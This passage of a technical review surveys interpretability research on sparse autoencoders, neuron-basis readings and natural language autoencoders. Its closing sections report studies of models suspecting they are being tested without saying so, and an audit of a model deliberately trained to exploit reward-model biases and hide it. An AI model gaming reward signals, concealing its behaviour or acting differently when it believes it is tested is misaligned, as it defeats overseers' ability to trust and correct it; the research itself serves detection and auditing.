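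Together, though, the unstable units of one run covered nearly the same subspace as those of another, so they were not pure noise. Two runs can cover the same subspace with different units. If each run's units were ten random perpendicular vectors in the same ten-dimensional space, fewer than one in ten would have a match above 0.7 in the other run. Sun and colleagues had described the same pattern for dense units.

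These results also count against the idea that SAEs barely move from their random starting points, which Korznikov and colleagues call lazy training. Suppose two runs start from unrelated random vectors, and each run turns one vector as far towards the same feature as the soft-frozen control's 0.8 floor allows. In GPT-2's 768 dimensions, each vector would end up with a cosine similarity of about 0.7 with the feature, and the two vectors would have a similarity of about 0.5 with each other, too low to count as a match. The stable units in GPT-2 must therefore have moved further than the control permits, and to similar places. The text could still explain this rather than anything GPT-2 learned, so the same experiment would be worth running on a random model.

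Showing that two SAEs behave alike does not replace this kind of test. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) states in its subtitle that functional behaviour does not guarantee reproducible features.

### The wrong number of active units

Feature splitting and absorption look like further evidence that units are arbitrary. If the units depend on dictionary size, it is unclear which size shows the model's features.

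Part of the trouble may come from L0. If a code is allowed too few active units, the autoencoder merges features that occur together, as in the earlier example of "female" and "Lily". If it is allowed too many, training need not find the true directions, because other dictionaries can reconstruct the input equally well. When the three features 120 degrees apart are present one at a time, $k = 1$ gives a perfect reconstruction only if the dictionary contains their three directions. With $k = 2$, four vectors pointing right, up, left and down can rebuild every point in the plane.

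On Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's artificial data, raising L0 made units miss their features less often but also produced more false activations. No design had both few misses and few false activations at any L0. The right L0 for a language model is unknown, and researchers usually choose it by weighing reconstruction against how easy the units are to interpret.

### The case for atomic features

Peng and colleagues argue that most of this instability is to be expected even if a model has a fixed set of true features. Their uniqueness theorem, described earlier, applies to dictionaries large enough to describe every vector exactly. Their second theorem, the recovery principle, covers real dictionaries, which are too small to do this and only approximate the vectors.

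Order the features from most to least common, and let $p_i$ be the share of inputs that contain feature $i$. For a dictionary with $m$ units, add up the frequencies of all the features that come after the first $m$:

$$T(m) = \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

The dictionary is then certain to recover every feature for which

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m)$$

where $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $m$. For example, suppose five features have frequencies of 55%, 30%, 10%, 3% and 2%, and the dictionary has three units. Then $T(3)$ is 5%. If $C$ were 5, the threshold would be 25%, and the dictionary would have to contain the first two. It might contain the third as well. As $m$ grows, $T(m)$ shrinks and the list of guaranteed features gets longer, but nothing drops off it.

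An analogy with words gives the intuition. Someone who sees a tree beside a pavement every day might invent one word for the pair, but would then need a second word meaning "without the pavement" to describe a tree on its own. Separate words for the tree and the pavement would work better. This argument works only if the features sometimes occur apart, which the theorem assumes. The theorem also assumes that the code is allowed to use the right number of units and that the dictionary's error is within a constant factor of the lowest possible. The group has published versions of the proofs that the proof checker Lean can verify.

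Three predictions follow. Many units in a small SAE should have matches in every larger one. SAEs trained on different text should share the features common in both. A large enough SAE should have units for both a general feature and its special cases, so a general unit that disappears as the dictionary grows should eventually come back.

The group tested these predictions on two models that turn whole texts into vectors, Google's Gemini Embedding 2 and Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, using 90 million texts and SAEs with 512 to 131,072 units. For the first two predictions, as reported earlier, agreement was about 70% across sizes and 26% to 59% across kinds of text. Comparing when units are active, and not just their vectors, gave somewhat lower agreement across sizes (60% and 66% for the two models). Larger SAEs kept about as many broad units as smaller ones and added rare ones. By contrast,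 clusters from a simple clustering method only became narrower as their number grew.

For the third prediction, they used categories with known levels, such as places, species and the first letters of words. Average recovery was best at every level with 65,536 or 131,072 units. The clearest example of a returning unit involves words that begin with "a". The table gives the share of words on which the most general "a" unit was active:

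| Units in the dictionary | Words in "ah-" | Words in "ab-" | Words in "ap-" | Words in "as-" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

In the middle row, separate units for "ab-", "ap-" and "as-" have taken over most of the general unit's cases, which is ordinary absorption. Peng and colleagues compare such units to molecules, since the vector of the "ab-" unit mixes a direction for "ab-" with a smaller amount of the direction for "a". The largest dictionary separates the two directions, and the general unit works again alongside the specific ones.

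They explain some polysemantic units in the same way. One unit in an SAE with 4,096 units was active on mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers films. The largest SAE had separate units for these.

The number of active units explains the general unit's return more simply than the size of the dictionary does. The group let larger SAEs use more active units, from 32 in the smallest to 128 in the two largest. When they allowed the smaller ones 128 as well, the dip disappeared. In this example, the general unit was lost because the code had too few active units. If the same is true of language models, allowing more active units could cure absorption without the nested structure of Matryoshka autoencoders. Peng and colleagues suspect that the large dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet also had too few active units.

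The matter is not settled, partly because the guarantee is weak. If frequencies fall off as $1/i^2$, the number of features it covers grows only with the square root of the dictionary size $m$, so doubling that number requires a dictionary four times as large. The group's simulations recovered many more features than the theorem guarantees, and the SAEs for the two embedding models apparently did too, so the theorem does not fully explain the results.

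The theorem also describes what a good enough dictionary contains, but it does not guarantee that training will find one. The failures on the crowded artificial data do not contradict the theorem, because it excludes cases where very different codes can give nearly the same vector, as happens with 20 of 3,200 features active in 100 dimensions. But the failures show that training can go badly wrong while reconstruction looks acceptable.

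The biggest limitation is still that these vectors summarise whole texts, whereas a hidden state must also help predict the next token and may hold position, grammar and much else. The group calls residual streams the natural next test. An embedding model with random weights would also be a useful control, because some of the agreement between SAEs could come from the texts. For example, the largest SAEs for the two embedding models had about 11,000 units with closely matching activity, on topics as specific as trade tariffs and mechanical bearings. Either both models learned these concepts, or the concepts are so prominent in the texts that any reasonable vector would reflect them.

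### Binary codes and these tests

None of the studies in this section tested a binary code. The closest is the coin-toss experiment by Cho and colleagues, in which the true features were known. But they reported only whether the total entropy was correct, and a code can have the correct entropy even if each of its units mixes several features.

*SynthSAEBench* would be easy to apply to binary codes, because its F1 score depends only on whether a unit is on. It might favour them, since most of its features have a similar strength when present. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found that making the strengths more variable lowered the F1 of every SAE, because weak features became hard to tell from interference. A binary code would have the same difficulty, and could not give the uncertain features a small value.

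The frozen random encoder would work unchanged for the binary TopK autoencoder of Quirke and colleagues, which would switch on the units with the $k$ largest random projections. For the design of Cho and colleagues, the control would need an added threshold, because their encoder has no bias. If hidden states were centred on zero, a unit with a random row of encoder weights would be on for about half of them, and training the decoder could not make the code sparse.

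ComSem, the description score of Cho and colleagues, ignores false positives and should give a nearly perfect score to a unit that is active on a single token. Random transformers would be a particularly revealing test for it because they produce many such units.

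## Learned codes against probes, neurons and written descriptions

Training an autoencoder for a large model takes a lot of compute, so it should do something that methods needing less compute cannot. In 2025, several groups compared SAEs with simple classifiers and ordinary prompts on the same tasks. In 2026, others argued for reading the model's own neurons instead, and Anthropic introduced an autoencoder whose code is a short English text.

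### Probing

Kantamneni and colleagues, whose test of binarised units was described earlier, mainly wanted to know whether SAE units make better probes. They used Gemma 2 9B and 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, which they made harder in four ways: few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test texts unlike the training texts. An SAE adds no information to the hidden state and usually loses some, but it should help in these conditions because if one of its units already matches the concept, the probe has less to learn from scarce or faulty examples.

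The baselines were logistic regression and four other standard classifiers, applied directly to the hidden state. The comparison simulated a researcher who tries several methods and keeps the one that does best on validation data. Adding SAE probes to the options did not consistently improve the results, although SAE probes did best on some datasets. SAE units also helped expose mislabelled examples and spurious correlations in the data, but simple baselines could do the same.

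In March 2025, Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result for one safety task, detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. A linear probe on the hidden state was almost perfect even on the hardest cases, which were kinds of harmful prompt missing from the training data. A single SAE unit couldn't fit the training data. About 20 units together could, and they did well on new prompts of the same kind, but distinctly worse than the linear probe on unfamiliar kinds. SAEs trained specifically on chat data closed about half of this gap. Because of these results, the team gave basic research on SAEs a lower priority, though it did not call them useless, and Google DeepMind still released Gemma Scope 2 that December.

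### Steering

*AxBench* (2025), a benchmark by Wu, Arora and colleagues, compares ways of detecting a concept and of steering a model towards it. In the steering test, Gemma 2 must follow an ordinary instruction, such as writing a poem, while bringing in a given concept, such as baseball. A language model rates each answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the instruction and for including the concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, and a 0 on any rating makes the overall score 0.

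On average across two layers in each of two model sizes, prompting scored about 0.89. LoRA, which fine-tunes a model by training a small set of added weights, scored 0.62, and SAE units scored 0.17. Difference-in-means, which steers along the line between the average hidden states of texts with and without the concept, also scored low, at 0.24.

The detection test scored each method by the probability that it ranks a text with the concept above one without it. Difference-in-means scored 0.94, and an SAE unit chosen by its written description scored 0.70. Choosing the unit with labelled examples instead raised the SAE's score to about 0.92. Many of the dictionaries evidently had a suitable unit that was not found using the published descriptions.

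Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, replied to the benchmark by replacing the descriptions. They took posts from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer sites whose users tag each post with its topics, and looked for units of the Gemma Scope SAEs that are active on posts with a particular tag. A unit counts as detecting a post if it is on for more than a certain share of the post's tokens. They scored each pairing of a unit and a tag with a modified F1:

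$$F_1^c = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + c\,FP + FN}, \qquad c = \frac{(1-\pi_0)\,\pi}{\pi_0\,(1-\pi)}$$

Here $TP$, $FP$ and $FN$ are the numbers of true positives, false positives and false negatives, $\pi$ is the share of posts that have the tag, and the pair set $\pi_0$ to 0.001. For a tag on 1% of posts, $c$ is about 10, so each false positive counts about ten times. A unit with 40 true positives, 10 false positives and 10 false negatives has an ordinary F1 of 0.8 but scores 0.42 with this weighting.

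They dropped tags with fewer than 50 posts and units with little influence on the output, then kept the 50 best pairings of tag and unit for each site. To steer the 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2, they fixed the chosen unit at a high value on every token. On several sites, the overall score came close to LoRA's score in the original benchmark. It stayed below the score for prompting, mainly because of lower scores for fluency and instruction-following. SAE units and prompts scored nearly the same on including the concept.

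It is hard to tell how far this answers *AxBench*, because several things changed at once. The tags are simpler than the old descriptions, and prompting scored higher with them too. Jørgensen and Hansen also chose a steering strength for each unit, whereas they say the benchmark had used one strength for all. Some of the gain does come from finding better units, because the selected units steered better than random ones even when both kept their old descriptions.

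The largest difference is in which concepts the test includes. It covers only the 50 pairings that matched best, so the score measures how well an SAE steers towards topics that it represents clearly. The SAE may have no unit that clearly represents the topic a user wants. The method also needs labelled data, whereas a main attraction of SAEs was that they do not.

The experiment's labelling method would work unchanged on a binary code because it uses only whether a unit is on. Steering, however, used values from 100 to 575, and the best value varied from unit to unit. A binary decoder allows only one strength, so a researcher would have to scale the dictionary vector by hand.

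### Prediction without control

A unit can reliably detect something and still be a poor means of controlling it. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) used the Gemma Scope 2 SAEs to look for units that predict when the 1- and 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 models will answer a multiple-choice question wrongly. They used eight datasets and varied the prompt format and answer order. Many units predicted errors, but often because they responded to the format, the topic or the letter of an answer.

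The group screened out such units and intervened on the rest, one at a time. They measured the gap between the model's scores for the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong answer. Intervening on the selected units changed this gap more than intervening on randomly chosen active units did, and corrected more wrong answers. Corrections were still rare, and the same intervention could help under one prompt format and hurt under another with the same meaning.

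The group also tested units chosen by an earlier method for detecting hallucinations, and 95.5% of them failed the screening. However, the screening is strict, because a unit fails if it is in the top fifth on any of four measures of unwanted influence. About 59% of units would fail if the four measures were unrelated.

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) summarise their argument in the title of their position paper, *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*. A researcher who already knows the concept can train a probe for it on labelled examples, and a general dictionary is unlikely to do better. If the researcher does not know what to look for, there is nothing to label, but the dictionary's thousands of units can suggest ideas. For example, the researcher could find which units are more active on headlines that many people clicked on, then test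 the resulting hypotheses on new headlines.

This fits the results so far, since the 2025 tests all began with a named concept. Discovery is harder to score because a list of suggestions always contains something plausible. In a fair test, the researcher has to uncover a hidden fact that the examiner already knows. Audits of deliberately misaligned models provide such a test, and SAEs have had mixed results in them, as discussed below in the comparison with written descriptions.

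### Judging neurons by what they add

An MLP already contains something like a code and a dictionary. In the gated MLPs of most current models, each neuron $i$ reads the hidden state $x$ along two directions and writes along a third:

$$a_i = \mathrm{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x), \qquad y = \sum_i a_i w_i$$

SiLU is a smooth function similar to ReLU. The neuron's value $a_i$ multiplies a fixed output vector $w_i$, just as a unit's value multiplies its dictionary vector. Summing these products over all neurons gives the MLP's output exactly, whereas a transcoder only approximates it. Neurons also need no further training and do not vary with an autoencoder's random seed. The usual objection to using neurons is that a single neuron may be active on several unrelated inputs.

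Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, a study from Anthropic's Fellows Program, argue that one should also look at what a neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active in a prompt about a password-cracking tool and in another about the author of a Gospel. The topics are unrelated, but in both prompts the neuron promotes the token "John", for John the Ripper and for the apostle. An automatic description of the texts that activate the neuron doesn't include the name.

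This is a meaningful test of superposition because each neuron's output vector is fixed. If a neuron represented both dragons and tax law, its vector would have to contain something for each, and every mention of a dragon would also push the model slightly towards tax law. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of the sampled cases. When they moved neurons' outputs to other layers, the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally stood for related concepts.

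*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay Cammarata published in October 2026, covers the neurons of Qwen3-32B. Because $a_i$ can be negative, a neuron can either add or subtract its vector, and Cammarata counts these two poles separately. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of poles do mainly one thing, apart from minor offshoots, while roughly 7% combine two related functions and 2% to 4% remain unexplained. By contrast, the OpenAI project that Cammarata had started, which described GPT-2's neurons in 2023, found about 1.7% of them interpretable by its most generous measure.

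Cammarata attributes most apparent mixtures to what the essay calls recursive generalization. A neuron that at first detects the letters "iy" comes to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which no longer contains "iy". Without this history, the neuron looks arbitrary. The essay also revisits InceptionV1, the image model whose last layer had seemed too mixed to interpret. After changes to the architecture that help deep layers learn, with no change in size or training data, 99% to 100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret.

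The 90% figure comes from preliminary audits, and Cammarata says it depends on how many weak activations one includes and on what counts as one thing. Under this approach, a neuron for the Titanic that is also weakly active on other voyages and on steam engines counts as representing one thing, with offshoots. A rater using the 2023 rubric of Bricken and colleagues might have called it unspecific. Some of the improvement since 2023 may therefore come from a more lenient standard, and some from newer models and better tools.

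### How few neurons are enough?

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, contains the measurements that go with the essay. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron values to zero on every token raised the model's loss by only 2.9%.

This is informative because random directions would probably give a different result. Along random directions instead of neurons, the values describing the same activity would roughly follow a bell curve, and the largest 7.8% of them would hold only about 38% of the squared length. Dropping the rest would probably do much more damage. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their study of what neurons do, as Korznikov and colleagues used random controls for SAEs, because a method that finds meaning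 in anything provides no evidence about neurons.

The group then had AI agents write descriptions of neurons, after tracing which earlier neurons drive each one and which later neurons use it. Given a description, a judge model could tell with 95% accuracy whether the neuron was active in a passage, when the alternatives were random text. Random text makes this test easy, as it does for SAE units. In a harder test, the group removed a neuron and substituted values predicted from its description. This repaired 73% of the repairable damage from the removal, though only for strong activations. The agents could also write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens, which would be difficult with only a vague description.

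Most of a neuron's influence comes from its top and bottom 3% of values, which are also the values that the descriptions predict best. Weak activations are harder to describe in SAE units too, but a neuron's weak values also apparently have little effect on the model. This gives some support for discarding weak activations, as a binary code does by design, but not for discarding the strengths of the strong ones.

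In January 2026, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE units for tracing how a model performs a task. Such a trace, called a circuit, contains only the components that matter for one behaviour, so it can be small even if the model needs many more neurons to process the same tokens fully.

That larger number is the subject of inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, a reply to Goodfire based on 23 open models. It keeps the allowed rise in loss at 2.9% and measures how many neurons each model needs per token:

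| Family | Model sizes | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

The share of neurons needed falls as models grow (from 37.9% to 21.5% in Gemma 3), but the number needed rises. Goodfire's figure of 7.8% of active neurons leaves out an expert that is on for every token. With that expert included, the same rule keeps about 18%, although ranking all neurons together lowers the share needed to 12%.

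The reply raises a second doubt about mixture-of-experts models. Their neurons look selective, but each expert processes only the tokens a router sends it. In two such models, grouping the tokens with a simple clustering method made the neurons look almost as selective. Much of the apparent selectivity in those two models therefore comes from sorting the tokens. Nobody has run this check on the model Goodfire used.

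### What this means for autoencoders

If neurons are as readable as these studies suggest, people could read an MLP's neurons directly and avoid the extra compute and approximation error of an SAE or transcoder.

In practice, neurons have so far shown much the same strengths and weaknesses as SAE units. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) chose neurons by their outputs and the texts that activated them, then used them to detect harmful text. The neurons did better than searching for keywords or similar passages, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. As steering vectors, they worked about as well as trained methods. They also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models, since a neuron in the fine-tuned model can be compared directly with the same neuron in the original, whereas units in two separately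 trained SAEs have no built-in correspondence.

The best argument for learned codes is that most of them describe the residual stream, whose coordinates have no special meaning, rather than neurons. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, thinks that something like superposition occurs in the residual stream but not in the neurons. The stream needs compression more because it has far fewer dimensions than there are neurons writing to it, and superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. On this view, Cammarata could be right about neurons even if the residual stream still needs a dictionary. Attention also writes to the stream, and a list of MLP neurons omits its contribution.

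A description in neurons is also much longer than one in SAE units. Across the 62 layers of the largest Gemma 3 model, 286,000 neurons average about 4,600 per layer for each token, while the Gemma Scope 2 dictionaries use between 10 and 150 units. The comparison is rough because the neurons keep the loss within 2.9% with every layer reduced at once, whereas researchers usually test one SAE at a time. Still, 4,600 descriptions per layer are too many for anyone to read, even if each is clear. When a fact is spread over many related neurons, a single unit that combines them may be a more useful description.

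That reply would be stronger if SAE units reliably grouped neurons that work together in the model's computation. An experiment could compare SAE units with neurons on the same MLP, at equal description length and equal loss, and test which lets a person predict the effect of an intervention more accurately.

### A code made of words

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train an autoencoder that encodes a hidden state as text instead of a list of units. The encoder, called the activation verbalizer, is a copy of the language model under study. It receives a prompt in which the hidden state replaces one token's vector, and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The decoder, called the activation reconstructor, is another copy of the model, cut off after the layer the hidden state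 came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map with a bias turns its last hidden state into a reconstruction of the original one.

The two networks were first trained on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5, which described what a language model would be representing at the end of a passage of text. The verbalizer learned to produce each summary from the matching hidden state, and the reconstructor learned to produce the hidden state from the summary. This training gave an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4.

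Training then continues on reconstruction alone. Words are discrete, so gradients cannot pass through them. Instead of a made-up slope like that of the binary designs, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues use reinforcement learning, with the reward

$$r(h, z) = -\lVert h - \hat{h}(z)\rVert^2$$

where $h$ is the hidden state, $z$ the description and $\hat{h}(z)$ the reconstruction. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same hidden state. If their squared errors are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, training makes the first more likely and the last less likely. Meanwhile, the reconstructor learns from the same descriptions by ordinary gradient descent. The finished autoencoders explained 60% to 80% of the variance, with all hidden states scaled to length 1.

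A text can carry more information than a sparse or binary code. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, 500 tokens could carry up to 8,300 bits, compared with about 1,400 for the GPT-2 SAE discussed earlier and at most 544 for a binary code with 32 of 131,072 units active. Ordinary English uses only a fraction of this capacity, but the reconstruction error doesn't require the text to be ordinary English. Training on summaries and a penalty for drifting too far from normal writing keep the descriptions readable. In early experiments without the training on summaries, some runs ended in garbled text while reconstruction improved.

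Text can express relations more easily than SAE units can. An SAE can switch on units for "user", "Russian" and "English", but it cannot express that the user is writing in English and may be a native speaker of Russian unless it has a unit for that combination. The drawback of text is that no part of it corresponds to a fixed direction, as an SAE unit does. The verbalizer is also an entire language model, so it may infer things that the hidden state does not contain. This is the most extreme form of the problem that worries Bricken and colleagues about strong encoders.

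### Are the descriptions true?

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first checked whether the verbalizer was passing hidden information to the other network through word order or unusual phrasing. If it were, rewriting the text would ruin the reconstruction. Paraphrasing the text, reordering its points and translating it into French made the reconstruction only slightly worse. Cutting the text to two or three sentences made it much worse, as would be expected for any ordinary description that lost content.

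False statements were a bigger problem. The descriptions often make verifiably false claims about the preceding text, and the rate of such claims did not fall during training. For a passage on Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a source that the passage never mentions. Claims about general themes were right more often than claims about details, and claims that recurred across neighbouring tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. Deleting true claims harmed the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, but the difference was too inconsistent to show whether an individual claim was true.

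Claims about what the model is thinking are harder to check. A separate test of the method, *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, therefore avoids calling an implausible description false, because nobody can rule out that it matches the model's computation. Researchers can test such claims by editing a description and steering the model with the change. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the descriptions indicated that it planned to end the next line with "rabbit". The researchers changed the rabbit in the description to a mouse, ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the outputs to the hidden state. The model then ended the line with "mouse" or "house" instead, though the steering worked only about half the time.

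Another way to test the descriptions is to change something that should affect the model's beliefs. Models sometimes suspect that they are being tested without saying so. The group took descriptions of 50 tokens from each response and flagged the response if any of them mentioned such a suspicion. This flagged more than 5% of responses in 10 of 16 test suites, and in seven of those 10 the model never voiced a suspicion. Steering the model towards the idea of a test raised the rate, while more realistic prompts lowered it or left it unchanged. The rate itself means little, because a grader that wrongly flagged one description in 1,000 would flag about 5% of responses. The method flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations.

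The most direct comparison between written descriptions and SAEs was an audit in which AI agents had to find out why a model behaved oddly. Anthropic had trained the model, a version of Claude Haiku 3.5, to exploit 47 supposed biases of reward models, which score answers during training, and to conceal this. The model had learned about the biases from invented documents describing a study at Oxford. Agents given written descriptions could identify the cause without seeing any training data. SAEs did not reliably help, with or without that data. They had a unit for chocolate in recipes, one of the biases, but none for the idea of exploiting reward models.

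Peng, Movva and colleagues recommend SAEs for this kind of discovery, so the result counts against that recommendation, but the comparison was uneven. Both the SAE and the natural language autoencoder were trained on general text, without the invented documents. However, the natural language autoencoder's verbalizer started as a copy of the audited model, which had been trained on those documents, so its descriptions may have come partly from what it had already learned about the behaviour. In earlier work, agents succeeded with an SAE trained on the model's own data. The layer also mattered, since descriptions from two-thirds of the way through the model identified individual biases but not their common cause.

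Written descriptions are also slow. For the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 3, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 H100 processors, and describing each hidden state takes about 500 tokens of output. An SAE encodes the same hidden state with one matrix multiplication, so it could monitor every token of a long session. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suggest using descriptions to form hypotheses and other methods to test them. They did this for a case in which Opus 4.6 reported 491 as the answer to a sum although a rigged tool had returned 492. The descriptions suggested that the model had already worked out the answer and ignored the tool. A trace through SAE units supported this, because a unit for "ends in 91" outweighed one for "ends in 92".

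In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change of emphasis. The team had long aimed to explain models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, which was the aim behind the autoencoders of Bricken and colleagues. Lindsey (2026) reports in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now gives more weight to work that could improve safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that a model does not write down and tracing unwanted behaviour to its causes.
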